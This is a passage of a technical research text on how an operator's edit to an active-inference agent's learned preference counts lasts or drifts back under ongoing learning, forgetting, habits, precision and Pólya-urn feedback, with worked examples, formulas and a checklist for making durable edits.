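Among later studies, *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an operator's edit. In its experiments, a built-in rule rewrites C at every step while the agent continues to learn A. The experiments can show how changing C affects what else the agent learns, but not whether a preference drifts back, because the agent does not learn C.

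The agent lives on a six-by-six grid with one food square and one water square, and it dies if its level of food, water or oxygen reaches zero. Drinking puts it under water, where it loses oxygen. "Interoceptive" refers to sensing the state of one's own body. This agent's interoceptive readings are noisy, so it has to infer its true levels. A is its model of how those levels produce the readings.

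The rule sets the preference for food to 15 minus the agent's estimate of its food level, and does the same for water. Both levels run from 0 to 10. If the agent estimates its food level at 3 and its water level at 8, food gets a value of 12 and water gets 7. These values are logarithms, so the difference of 5 makes food about 150 times as probable as water under C. When the agent believes one level is almost zero, the rule gives the other resource a value of −500, which in practice rules it out.

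Grimbly and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed C and with a method that sharpened the agent's reading of its most urgent need. On 11 layouts of the grid, agents with a fixed C and no sharpening survived for an average of 56% of each 120-step episode. Rewriting C raised this to 67%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 27. Sharpening alone gave 83%, and the two methods together gave 94%. In a further experiment on 72 new layouts, rewriting C produced an average gain of 8 points, with an interval of roughly 5 to 12.

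The effect on learning matters more for an operator. C does not appear in the rule that updates A, yet agents whose preferences changed learned a different A. In a separate set of longer runs, the share of possible body levels they visited was about 7 to 12 percentage points smaller. Grimbly and colleagues found that these agents' models were less accurate on average across all levels but slightly more accurate on the levels they visited. The agents learned from different experience because they visited different levels, not because they had become worse at learning. The parts of A for the levels they rarely visited stayed close to their starting values.

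An operator's edit to C should have a similar side effect, at least if it changes where the agent goes. The agent will keep revising what it knows about the places it now visits and stop revising the rest. Grimbly and colleagues' agents began with a vague model, so the parts they neglected stayed vague. An agent edited late in its life would already have a detailed model of its old surroundings, and the edit would leave that model largely unchanged.

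The rule also limits what an operator could do with this agent. As with the agent of Cao and colleagues, a direct edit to the food or water preference would last only until the next step, so the operator would have to change the rule. The operator could not edit a preference for oxygen, because the rule sets preferences only for squares the agent can walk to, and no square stands for air. The agent recovers oxygen by staying on land, so an operator who wanted it to take more care to avoid running low could only make water less attractive, which might leave the agent thirsty.

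## Writing the edit so that later learning does not overwrite it

To correct a learned preference, an operator has to decide which numbers to overwrite and how large to make the new ones. In an agent that learns by counting, these two decisions largely determine how long the correction lasts, and the operator can work out that duration before making the edit.

We assume for now that the edit does not change what the agent observes. Real agents act on their preferences, so their observations do change, but holding the observations fixed shows the effect of the numbers alone. How long each edit lasts then follows from the update rule, though nobody has measured this in a running agent.

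### Four edits that produce the same preference

Suppose the junction agent has preference counts (c) of 90 for H and 10 for G. Its preference distribution (C) gives H a probability of 0.9, and the operator wants G to have 0.9 instead. The learning rate (η) is 1 and the agent forgets nothing. The operator could write the new probabilities into C without changing the counts, swap the counts, add 800 to the count for G, or reset the counts to 1 for H and 9 for G.

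Immediately after any of these edits, C gives G a probability of 0.9. The edits differ in how many updates it takes for H to become as probable as G, at which point the agent no longer prefers either.

| Edit | Counts for H and G | Total count (K) | Updates if the agent observes only H | Updates if 80% of observations are H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change C alone | 90 and 10 | 100 | C reverts at the next update | C reverts at the next update |
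| Swap the counts | 10 and 90 | 100 | 80 | About 134 |
| Add 800 to G | 90 and 810 | 900 | 720 | About 1,200 |
| Reset the counts | 1 and 9 | 10 | 8 | About 14 |

Changing C alone fails because the agent computes C from the counts. If it next observes H, it recomputes the probability of H as 91/101, or 0.90, and overwrites the operator's numbers. In Pepper, the mechanism that Sajid, Tigas and colleagues built, the edit would be lost even sooner, because Pepper plans with a new C that it samples at random from the Dirichlet distribution defined by the counts.

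After the swap, G leads by 80 counts. Each observation of H closes the gap by one, so H draws level after 80 updates if the agent observes only H. If 80% of observations are H, the gap closes by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per update on average, so H draws level after about 80/0.6 ≈ 133 updates, though chance typically shifts this by about 15 either way. H would need 800 updates to return to 0.9 even if the agent observed only H, and with 80% H it would approach 0.8 but never pass it.

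The reset clears the history that produced the wrong preference, but it leaves so few counts that the next eight observations can undo the correction.

A test straight after the edit may make the reset look like the strongest edit, even though it will fade first. In agents that plan with expected logarithms, small counts exaggerate the difference between outcomes. The reset's counts of 1 and 9 make the agent favour G by about 15 to 1, compared with 9.4 to 1 for the swap's counts of 10 and 90. At a policy precision (γ) of 1, the agent therefore turns right 94% of the time after the reset and 90% of the time after the swap.

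In an agent that samples C, as Pepper does, small counts make the preference noisy instead. With counts of 1 and 9, the sampled probability of G has a standard deviation of 0.09. The swap reduces that to 0.03.

How many episodes 80 updates take depends on how the agent stores its counts. If an episode has 15 steps and every step adds to the same pair of counts, the swap could be undone in the sixth episode. If the agent keeps separate counts for each time step, as in the small frozen lake, each pair gains one observation per episode, so the same edit lasts 80 episodes.

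### Calculating how long an edit will last

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let m₀ be the probability that the edit gives an outcome, so the count for that outcome starts at K·m₀. Over n updates the agent adds ηn to its counts. If a fraction f of its observations are of that outcome, ηn·f of the addition goes to it. The outcome's probability under C is then

(K·m₀ + ηn·f) / (K + ηn)

This is a weighted average of what the operator wrote and what the agent has since observed. K is the weight on the edit, and ηn is the weight on experience. Subtracting f shows how much of the original gap between them remains:

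gap after n updates = (m₀ − f) · K / (K + ηn)

The gap halves when ηn = K, which takes 100 updates after the swap. If the agent's observations match its old preferences (90% H), the probability of G falls from 0.9 to 0.5 over those updates, which undoes half the correction.

The rule depends only on the ratio of K to η. A total of 10 in an agent with η = 0.1 lasts as long as a total of 100 in an agent with η = 1. An operator who copies counts from one agent to another therefore needs to compare the agents' learning rates.

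Rearranging the formula gives the total needed to keep the probability above some threshold t for n updates:

K ≥ ηn · (t − f) / (m₀ − t)

Suppose 80% of observations will be H, so f = 0.2 for G, and the operator wants the edit to hold for 1,000 updates. Keeping G from falling below 0.5 takes a total count of 750. Keeping it from falling below 0.8 takes 6,000, because G starts at 0.9 and has little room to fall. Starting G at 0.95 would reduce that total to 4,000, but the preference would then start out stronger than the operator wanted.

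Estimating f is hard. The agent's log from before the edit is a poor guide, because the agent was seeking H then and probably observed H more often than an agent seeking G would. In the worst case, f is zero, and the operator would need 1,250 to keep G above 0.5 and 8,000 to keep it above 0.8.

### Overwriting counts or adding to them

Adding 800 to the count for G lasts nine times as long as the swap, but only because the total is nine times as large. Overwriting the counts with 90 for H and 810 for G would produce exactly the same agent. However, overwriting lets the operator choose the target and the total separately. With addition, the agent's history fixes the total for a given target, because the 90 old counts for H remain and can only make up a tenth of the total if it is 900.

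An agent with ten times the experience, and counts of 900 and 100, would need 8,000 more counts, for a total of 9,000. A target of 0.99 would also bring the original agent's total to 9,000, because its 90 counts for H would have to be one hundredth of the total.

Adding counts becomes a problem if the operator changes their mind. The counts are now 90 and 810, so returning H to 0.9 by the same method would take another 7,200 counts for H. Switching back to G would then take 64,800 more for G. Each reversal multiplies the total by nine, so ordinary experience changes the agent's preferences less and less.

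Addition has some practical advantages. If the agent forgets nothing, the operator can undo the edit by subtracting the 800, without losing what the agent has learned in the meantime. Addition also can't erase an observation that arrives after the operator reads the counts but before they write them back. And if there are more than two outcomes, adding to one of them leaves the agent's relative preferences among the others unchanged.

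Overwriting still seems the better default, because it lets the operator choose how long the edit should last instead of leaving that to the counts the agent has already accumulated. The operator should first save the old counts somewhere the agent's software won't load them from.

### What forgetting does to a heavy edit

Large totals help much less if the agent forgets. With a forgetting rate (λ), the update becomes

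c ← (1 − λ)c + η·o

Shrinking every count by the same proportion leaves C unchanged but reduces the total, so each new observation moves C further than it otherwise would.

After n updates, K(1 − λ)ⁿ remains of the operator's counts. The observations since the edit have also faded, the oldest most of all, and together they contribute

η · [1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ] / λ

This can never exceed η/λ, however long the agent runs. The edit and the new experience carry equal weight when the two quantities are equal, which happens after

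n = ln(1 + Kλ/η) / (−ln(1 − λ))

With η = 1, the formula gives these numbers of updates:

| Total count (K) | No forgetting | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 69 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 693 | 239 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,397 | 459 | 66 |

Without forgetting, an edit with ten times the total lasts ten times as long. With λ = 0.01, each further tenfold increase adds only about 229 updates, because the agent loses 1% of what remains of the edit at every step. Forgetting therefore shrinks the advantage of adding 800. If the agent observes only H, then H draws level after 210 updates instead of 720 when the operator adds 800, and after 59 instead of 80 with the swap. The reset still lasts 8 updates, too few for forgetting to matter.

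Turning forgetting off would restore the longer lifetimes, but the agent may need to forget for other reasons. Pancham (2021), in *Discrete state-space active inference in nonstationary environments*, tested whether forgetting helps an agent cross a grid while a simulated wind changes direction in a regular cycle. The agent forgot part of its learned transition model (B), not its preferences. A constant forgetting rate made the agent slower to reach the goal. A sliding memory window could make it significantly faster, but only when the goal was close enough to reach within one trial.

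If a constant forgetting rate doesn't help the agent keep up with changes in its surroundings, an operator has less reason to leave it on and let it gradually undo an edit. But Pancham tested only one kind of change in one kind of task, and forgetting might still help an agent whose surroundings change in other ways.

### Checking which way the forgetting setting works

Programs often call the forgetting setting omega (ω), and a larger value can mean either more forgetting or less. In ActiveInference.jl, ω is the fraction of the old count that the agent keeps, so a larger value means less forgetting. A larger ω also meant less forgetting when Smith, Friston and Whyte published *A step-by-step tutorial on active inference and its application to empirical data* in 2022. They revised the accompanying scripts on 28 August 2024, and since then a larger ω has meant more forgetting.

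An operator who wants the agent to lose 1% of its counts per update would set ω to 0.99 under the old convention. If the new convention is the reverse, that setting makes the agent lose 99% instead. After a swap, the counts of 10 and 90 shrink to 0.1 and 0.9, and a single observation of H puts H ahead at 1.1. People who adapted the scripts before the change may still have the old version, so the operator can tell which convention applies by checking whether the line that multiplies the old count uses ω or 1 − ω.

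Another script estimates η and ω from a person's choices. It keeps both between 0 and 1 and starts the search at 0.5, where the two conventions for omega agree. The 0.5 values are starting guesses for fitting data, but someone could easily leave them in place when building an agent. With η and λ both at 0.5, new experience would outweigh a total of 100 after 7 updates.

The scripts use a single omega to control forgetting across the whole model. An operator who reduces forgetting to preserve an edit would therefore also make the agent slower to discard outdated beliefs about the world, unless they first gave the preferences a separate omega. They would also have to write the preference update themselves, because preferences in the scripts are set by hand.

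### Forgetting that brings the old preference back

The 2024 revision also made each count's initial value a floor, to keep counts from falling implausibly low. This is harmless if every count started at 1. But suppose someone saved the junction agent with its counts of 90 and 10, restarted it from that file, and then swapped the counts. If the code applies the same floor to preferences and still holds the values from the restart, the next update raises H back to at least 90. G is still near 90, so its probability falls from 0.9 to about 0.5, which undoes half the correction.

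Other agents forget towards a stored starting point instead of towards zero. *Active inference and the two-step task* uses a rule of this kind to model people who make two choices in a row to win a reward:

c ← (1 − ν)c + ν·c₀

where c₀ holds the starting counts and ν sets the speed of the return. The paper gives a practical reason for the design, which is that very small counts can make the computation unstable. Its counts record how often each choice paid off, so they describe beliefs about the world, not preferences.

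If the rule were used for preferences, it could reverse an edit without any new evidence. Suppose c₀ still contains 90 and 10 after the operator swaps the current counts. With ν = 0.01, the counts for the two outcomes become equal after 69 updates, even if the agent has observed neither outcome. C then keeps moving towards 0.9 for H. This is quite possible in the two-step model, because it can apply the rule to options that a person hasn't tried lately.

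If the operator also edits the stored counts, c₀, the same rule helps preserve the edit. Suppose the current and stored counts are both 100 for H and 900 for G, and the agent adds each new observation with η = 1. If it observes only H, the probability of G falls to about 0.82 and stays there, because the rule keeps moving the counts back towards their stored values. With forgetting towards zero, the same 1,000 counts would eventually disappear.

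The two-step model can also make forgetting depend on surprise, so that an unexpected outcome makes the agent discard more of its earlier counts. This could be a problem for an operator, because if the agent measures surprise against its edited preferences, H becomes the surprising outcome, and observing H removes more of the edit than observing G would. If every H removed 20% of the counts, H's count would equal G's 13 updates after a swap. It would actually take somewhat longer, since H would become less surprising each time.

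### A checklist for writing the edit

1. Find the array that the planner uses. If the agent computes C from counts, edit the counts. Names can mislead: Pepper can learn preferences over either rewards or hidden states, and it keeps the counts for states in an array called d, the letter that most other software uses for beliefs about the starting state.

2. Check the units. In the simplified script from Smith and colleagues, C holds logarithms, which the code exponentiates before use. Writing 10 and 90 there would make G e⁸⁰ times as probable as H. A ratio of nine to one needs a difference of only 2.2.

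3. Choose the total deliberately. Read η and λ from the agent's current settings, decide how many updates the edit has to survive, and work out K from those. If there is a separate set of counts for each time step, each one needs its own total.

4. Make the edit between updates. Pepper, for example, updates its counts only at the end of an episode. If the agent has already observed H 60 times when the operator swaps the counts mid-episode, those 60 observations still arrive afterwards. They alone would raise the probability of H from 0.1 to 0.44.

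5. Look for other copies of the old values. These include saved files, initial counts that serve as a floor, and any stored starting point for forgetting. Programs that simulate a series of trials may also create one copy of the agent per trial and carry the learned counts forward, in which case an edit to a later copy is lost when that trial begins.

6. In a hierarchical agent, find out whether a higher level supplies the preferences of the lower one. SPM has an optional field for this, called linkC. The operator then has to edit the higher level, or the software will replace the correction the next time it passes preferences down.

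7. Let the agent make one update, then read both the counts and C again. C should have moved by about η/(K + η) at most if the agent forgets nothing. A larger jump suggests that the operator edited the wrong array or that something has restored the old values.

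## How the agent's own behaviour strengthens or reverses the edit

The lifetimes calculated so far assume that the edit doesn't change what the agent observes. But an agent that now prefers G will turn right more often, and so observe G more often. After the swap to counts of 10 for H and 90 for G, the agent may turn left only one time in ten, and its behaviour then preserves the edit. Under other settings, the same feedback between preferences and observations reverses the edit.

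The results below follow from the update equations and from theorems about urn models, a family of random processes. Nobody has measured them in an edited agent.

### The loop at the junction

At the junction, the expected free energy of a turn is −ln C(o), so the policy rule becomes

P(choose o) ∝ E_o · C_o^γ

In terms of the counts, whose total cancels, this is

P(choose G) = E_G·c_G^γ / (E_G·c_G^γ + E_H·c_H^γ)

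The agent observes the outcome it chose, adds η to that outcome's count and chooses again. The same loop led some agents on the frozen lake to seek out holes.

On average, one pass through the loop changes the probability of G under C by

η · [P(choose G) − C_G] / (K + η)

The preference for G therefore grows if the agent chooses G on more than a fraction C_G of its trips, and shrinks if it chooses G on fewer. An agent with C_G = 0.8 that chooses G on 64% of its trips is losing the correction, even though it chooses G most of the time and the edit looks as if it has worked.

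### Precision of 1: a Pólya urn

With equal habits and γ = 1, the agent chooses G with probability C_G. The expected change is zero, so on average the edit neither fades nor grows.

This is a Pólya urn. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn of red and black balls, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The balls play the part of the preference counts. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the main result. The share of red balls settles down, because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the whole, but the value at which it settles is random. For the junction agent, the long-run share of G follows a Beta distribution, the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet:

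long-run C_G ~ Beta(c_G/η, c_H/η)

With η = 1, the swap and the reset to 1 and 9 both give an average long-run share of 0.9, but the share varies more after the reset. Its standard deviation is about 0.03 after the swap and 0.09 after the reset, and its chance of ending below 0.8 is 0.3% after the swap and 13% after the reset. The reset still does much better than it did against a stream of H, which undid it in 8 updates. H now has only a 1 in 512 chance of ending ahead. Half of the eventual variance appears within the first K updates, so much of any drift will happen early.

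The Beta distribution arises because the probability of any sequence of turns depends only on how many went each way, not on their order. The sequence therefore looks just like tosses of a biased coin whose bias somebody picked at the start. Anyone reading the agent's log might conclude that the world supplies G at a steady rate, such as 87%, when nothing in the world sets that rate.

With forgetting, the agent eventually prefers one outcome completely. Suppose λ = 0.01, so that after the swap the agent's total stays at 100 and each observation keeps moving C by 1% of the remaining distance. Pemantle describes an equivalent urn in which the additions grow over time. If the additions never become small relative to the contents, the share ends at 0 or 1. The average still can't move, so an edit to 0.9 has a 90% chance of ending in a complete preference for G and a 10% chance of ending in a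 complete preference for H. This takes roughly 1/λ² updates, or 10,000 here, so an operator who checked after 500 might see nothing wrong.

### Precision above or below 1

At γ = 2, an agent with C_G = 0.9 chooses G 98.8% of the time. Because this is above 90%, the preference for G strengthens, and the agent then chooses G even more often. With equal habits, this happens whenever C_G is above one half. Below one half, the same process strengthens the preference for H instead.

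Pemantle describes the same process in a market where buyers favour a technology in proportion to a power of its market share. If the power is above 1, an even split is unstable and one technology eventually takes the whole market. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023) state in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* that, if an outcome with count k is drawn with probability proportional to F(k), one outcome wins all but finitely many draws exactly when the sum of 1/F(k) over all k is finite for at least one outcome. For F(k) = k^γ, this means γ > 1.

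The proof gives each outcome a clock that rings after a random wait, which averages 1/F(k) when the outcome's current count is k. The agent's next choice is the outcome whose clock rings first, which reproduces the right probabilities. If the waiting times have a finite sum, a clock can ring infinitely often in a finite time. One clock does so first, and the agent eventually stops making the other choice for good.

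The smaller edit can now lock in faster. At γ = 2, multiplying the probabilities of each successive right turn gives a 33% chance that the agent never turns left again after the swap, and an 89% chance after the reset. The reset leaves only one count for H, so the agent has little reason to turn left again.

Edits close to one half are less likely to hold. Applied to γ = 2, a result for large urns cited by Gottfried and Grosskinsky implies that an edit to 0.53 holds about 85% of the time when the counts total 100, and more than 99.9% of the time when they total 1,000. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) proves that a lead at large counts tends to last. An outcome that starts with 52% of a large total will very probably never fall to 51%.

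But a clear leader can take a long time to emerge when the counts start small. Oliveira shows that the chance of the contest still being close after n draws falls only as n^(1−γ). At γ = 1.24, running the agent for 10,000 updates instead of 100 cuts that chance by a factor of only three.

If γ is below 1, the share of G approaches a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the edit. With equal habits, that limit is one half. At γ = 0.5, the share after the swap falls from 0.9 to about 0.63 after 1,000 updates and 0.54 after 10,000. According to *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024), one outcome eventually takes a permanent lead if the sum of 1/F(k)² is finite, which here means γ above one half. An agent with γ = 0.8 may therefore favour G forever, but by a shrinking margin.

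So a precision of exactly 1 is a knife edge between two quite different fates, and it is also the starting value in the tutorial scripts of Smith and colleagues, where γ then changes as the agent acts. Two other settings matter as much as γ:

- **Planning horizon.** An agent with a separate preference for each time step, like those on the frozen lake, has a feedback exponent of 4γ if it expects to spend four steps at an outcome.
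- **Action precision.** The scripts also have a setting called alpha (α), and the routine that fits it to people's choices starts its search at 16. If the software raises each action's probability to the power α before drawing an action, the exponent becomes αγ.

An operator who reads γ = 1 from the settings may therefore be editing an agent whose preferences are strongly self-reinforcing. To find the real exponent, the operator can double the ratio between the two counts in a copy of the agent and measure how much the odds of its choices change. The exponent is 1 if the odds double and 2 if they quadruple.

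### An old habit can undo the edit

In a standard test for habits in animals, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food, let it eat its fill of that food, and see whether it still presses. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* explains that long training in a stable environment can produce a habit that no longer responds when the outcome loses value. Editing the junction agent's C is roughly like feeding the rat, since it lowers the value of the old outcome without changing the habit.

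Suppose the agent has a fixed habit prior of 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, and the operator swaps the preference counts. At γ = 1, the habit's nine-to-one bias towards H cancels the edited preference's equal bias towards G, so the agent turns right half the time. Half is well below the 0.9 preference for G, so that preference starts to fall, and the agent turns right less often as it falls.

The preference counts draw level after about 140 updates. H returns to its old probability of 0.9 after about 1,460 updates, then passes it, reaching 0.98 after 10,000. The count for G keeps growing, but only as the ninth root of the count for H, so its share goes to zero. A larger total delays the drift in proportion. If the operator wrote 100 and 900 instead of 10 and 90, the counts would draw level after about 1,400 updates, and the agent would still end up preferring H. Gottfried and Grosskinsky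 prove more generally that when F(k) is proportional to k, the outcome with the largest fixed advantage always takes over, however far behind it starts.

At γ = 2, the outcome depends on the strength of the edit. The preference holds steady on average where P(choose G) = C_G. Solving this for any γ above 1 gives

C_G / C_H = (E_H / E_G)^(1/(γ − 1))

This is a tipping point. Above it the edit strengthens, and below it the edit decays. For the agent with the 0.9 habit and γ = 2, the ratio is 9, so the tipping point is a share of exactly 0.9. Other habits and precisions give these values for G:

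| Habit for H and G | γ = 1.24 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Even a mild habit can override a strong edit if the precision is only a little above 1. Most earlier work missed this interaction. *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes* (2016) notes that researchers had mostly studied either "fitness", its term for a fixed advantage like E, or the strength of feedback, and rarely both together.

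The swap puts the agent exactly on its tipping point at γ = 2, so chance decides. The clocks give approximate odds that an edit will hold:

| Edited share of G | Total count (K) of 100 | Total count (K) of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 16% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 55% | 52% |
| 0.92 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

Against a fixed stream of observations, a larger total always made an edit last longer. When the agent's own behaviour affects what it observes, a larger total makes the result more predictable, so an edit below the tipping point is more likely to fail. The extra counts still slow the decline, which may be a disadvantage because the operator has longer to conclude wrongly that the edit worked. The agent in the earlier example, which turns right 64% of the time, is this agent after an edit to 0.8. With a total of 100, H takes about 156 updates to catch up.

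### When the habit is learning too

The habit can change. In *Active inference and learning*, Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016) describe agents that acquire habits by observing their own goal-directed behaviour. A habit in their model is a special policy that determines the next state from the current one, regardless of time or context. They regard habit formation as inevitable once an agent considers the hypothesis that a habit is enough to reach its goals.

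The simpler method of counting policies is easier to follow at the junction. Suppose the agent's history has left it with habit counts of 90 for left and 10 for right, and the operator swaps only the preference counts. With γ = 1, left has a weight of 90 × 10 and right has a weight of 10 × 90, so the agent is equally likely to go either way. Each left turn now adds one to both numbers for left. After k left turns and m right turns, the weights are

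left: (90 + k)(10 + k)

right: (10 + m)(90 + m)

Both sides follow the same function, so neither has an advantage. But the function grows with the square of the number of turns, so the feedback is as strong as it would be at γ = 2 without a learned habit. The agent is undecided for a while, then makes only one of the two choices. In general, a learned habit adds 1 to the exponent, so the agent eventually settles on one choice for any γ above zero.

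Whether the agent settles on G or H depends on which record has the larger total count. If the operator writes preference counts of 100 and 900, the agent's first choice is still even. But a few dozen balanced turns move the smaller habit record towards one half much faster than they move the larger preference record, so the agent starts to favour G and almost always settles on it. If the preference counts are instead 10 and 90 and the habit counts are 900 and 100, the preference record moves towards one half faster, and the agent almost always settles on H.

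A large total is therefore more effective against a learned habit than a fixed one. No total is large enough to overcome a fixed habit at γ = 1, whereas overcoming a learned habit requires a total that outweighs the agent's record of its past actions. That record may be very long if the agent has been operating for a long time.

### Outcomes the agent cannot avoid

So far the agent has observed only the outcomes it chose, but in most environments some outcomes occur whatever the agent does. Suppose H occurs on a random 10% of steps, regardless of which way the agent turns. The agent's model doesn't anticipate this, so its choice rule stays the same.

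With equal habits and γ = 1, the agent now observes G with probability 0.9·C_G instead of C_G. The small shortfall has a direction, so it accumulates. With η = 1, the expected share of G after n updates is approximately

0.9 · (K / (K + n))^0.1

For a total of 100, this gives an average of 0.84 after 100 updates, 0.71 after 1,000 and 0.57 after 10,000. The average reaches one half after about 36,000 updates and keeps falling towards zero. The drift is so slow that random variation could easily hide it in a trial of a few hundred steps.

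If the world imposes both outcomes, the agent's preferences drift towards the mix of imposed outcomes. In the Friedman urn, a well-known case that Pemantle discusses, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other colour. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only 1 of the other, the urn ends up evenly split. For the junction agent at γ = 1, a small share of unavoidable observations eventually determines the whole preference, and the operator's edit affects only how long that takes. Even an agent that chose freely on 99% of steps would end up with preferences that match the imposed mix, though extremely slowly.

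A higher precision can resist this. At γ = 2, the share of G holds steady where

0.9 · C_G² / (C_G² + C_H²) = C_G

Apart from zero, this has two solutions, 0.885 and 0.565. The higher one is stable, so an edit to 0.9 will usually settle near 0.885. The lower one is unstable and is the new tipping point, up from 0.5 without the imposed outcomes. Pemantle gives theorems showing that such a process can settle at a stable solution but, given ordinary random variation, has zero probability of settling at an unstable one.

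As the world imposes H more often, the two solutions move closer together. At γ = 2, they meet and disappear when H is imposed on about 17% of steps, and no edit holds above that rate. At γ = 3, the limit is 25%.

Habits and imposed outcomes are worse in combination. At γ = 2, an edit to 0.95 would survive either the fixed 0.9 habit or H being imposed on 10% of steps alone. With both, the equation has no solution above zero, and every edit eventually drifts back to H. An operator who tested the two problems separately would miss this drift.

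The agent keeps some of its preference for G if it has learned to expect the impositions. Risk measures the mismatch between whole distributions, so when the agent prefers mostly G and a little H, an occasional H doesn't count against turning right. A calculation for γ = 1 and equal habits has the share of G falling substantially, from 0.9 to about 0.6, but settling there instead of sliding to zero.

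### Curiosity and sampled preferences

The junction agent knows where each turn leads, so it has nothing to find out. An agent that is still learning its likelihood model (A) also gives some weight to novelty. In an example script by Smith and colleagues, each tenfold increase in the counts for A cuts the novelty term to a tenth, from about 0.5 to 0.05 and then 0.005. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that, for feedback such as k^γ with γ above 1, the tipping points at large totals don't move if the attraction F(k) changes by a factor that approaches 1 as k grows. A novelty bonus that shrinks like this changes the attraction by such a factor, so it can influence the early choices but not those tipping points. At first it would probably help the edit, since the agent already knows the left end well and has more to learn on the right.

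Some sources of information don't run out. If the agent could learn something new and useful from a sign at the left end in every episode, it would keep going there to read it. Each visit would add to the count for H and affect C much as an imposed outcome would.

Sampling its preferences, as Pepper does, makes no difference to an agent's behaviour at the junction when γ = 1 and habits are equal. The sampled probabilities average to C_G, so the agent is still a Pólya urn.

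Thompson sampling usually favours the preferred outcome even more strongly. It draws one sample and takes the best option according to that sample. The Bayesian learner in *Active Inference* used it on models of the world. If an agent applied it to preferences, it would draw a C and go to the outcome with the higher probability. With counts of 1 and 9, it would choose G 99.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the ordinary agent at γ = 1. This is like having a high precision that rises with the total count, so the agent's choices would reinforce an edit above one half, and the Beta result would no longer apply.

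### When the edit drifts back

Whether ordinary learning reverses a correction is therefore conditional. Here "exponent" means the overall strength of feedback from C to behaviour, including the planning horizon and action precision. If the agent does not forget, a preference for G tends to weaken or reverse under any of these conditions:

- The exponent is below 1 and the habit isn't learning. With equal habits the agent drifts towards indifference, and an old habit takes it past that to a preference for H.
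- The exponent is exactly 1 and something favours H, either a fixed habit or outcomes that the agent can't avoid and doesn't expect.
- The exponent is above 1, but the edited share of G is below the tipping point. Old habits and unavoidable observations of H both raise that point.
- The world imposes H so often that there is no tipping point left to exceed.
- The agent also learns its habits, and its record of past turns to the left outweighs the edited preference counts.

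With forgetting and an exponent of exactly 1, an edit to 0.9 has a one in ten chance of reversing completely, even if nothing favours H.

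## How learned world models can restore the old behaviour

So far the junction agent has known exactly where each turn leads. Most agents have to learn this, and they learn it from trips they made under their old preferences. Editing the preference distribution (C) doesn't erase what they learned. If that past experience makes the new goal look hard to reach, the agent may keep seeking the old outcome, or return to it after briefly trying the new one, even though C stays as the operator wrote it.

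Experiments have shown that a poor model can trap an agent, but the effects of an edit have to come from calculation.

### A goal that looks out of reach

Suppose the right-hand branch has a gate that used to stick, so a trip can end in H, G or failure. C does not learn, and after the edit it gives H a probability of 0.09, G 0.90 and failure 0.01. Turning left leads to H for certain, so its risk is −ln 0.09, or 2.41. Turning right leads to G with a learned probability p and otherwise fails, so its risk is

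p · ln(p / 0.90) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / 0.01)

With equal habits, the agent behaves as follows:

| Learned chance of reaching G (p) | Risk of turning right | Turns right at γ = 1 | Turns right at γ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.20 | 31% | 0.2% |
| 0.345 | 2.41 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 68% | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

The two turns score equally when p is about 0.345. Below that, the agent favours H, even though C makes G ten times as probable as H.

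The value for failure has a large effect, though someone who thinks only about the old and new goals could easily overlook it. If the operator had written 0.05 for failure and 0.86 for G, the risk of turning right at p = 0.2 would have been 1.93, and the agent would have favoured G.

The agent might have learned p = 0.2 from five early trips, on which the gate opened once and stuck four times. Those trips would have left counts of 1 and 4 in its transition model (B). Someone has since repaired the gate, but the agent preferred H and had little reason to go back and check. After the edit, two successful trips would raise p to 3/7, which is enough to make the agent favour G. At γ = 1 it would soon make those trips. At γ = 8 it tries the right-hand branch only about once in 590 choices, and an agent that always takes the best-scoring policy never tries it. If the counts were 100 and 400 instead,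 the agent would need 111 successful trips.

If the agent also learns C, the delay weakens the edit. Suppose the preference counts initially total 1,000 and the agent observes H 590 times before its first trip to the right. By then, C gives H a probability of 0.43, and the gap in risk between the two turns has grown from 0.8 to 2.8.

An agent can also adopt the new goal and then abandon it. Suppose its counts for the gate are 2 and 2, so p is 0.5, and it always takes the best-scoring policy. It turns right immediately after the edit, and the operator concludes that the correction has worked. If the gate sticks on the first two trips, p falls to 2/6 and the agent returns to H permanently. This has a 4% chance of happening even if the gate now opens 80% of the time.

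A little bad experience discourages an agent from turning right more than complete ignorance does. An agent that thinks a right turn is equally likely to end in H, G or failure assigns that turn a risk of 1.27, well below the 2.41 for H. It would therefore try the right-hand branch, while an agent that had seen the gate stick four times out of five would not.

### Models fitted to the old goal

*Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) shows how strongly preferences shape a learned transition model. A simulated bacterium observes whether it is facing up or down a chemical gradient, then either runs forward or tumbles, which turns it in a random direction. It learns how each action affects whether it faces up or down the gradient.

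Agents that preferred to face up the gradient gathered most of their data while running up it, and learned less about everything else. Agents trained with the opposite preference mostly learned about running down the gradient. If an operator reversed a trained agent's preference, the agent would therefore have only a sketchy model of the behaviour it was now supposed to start.

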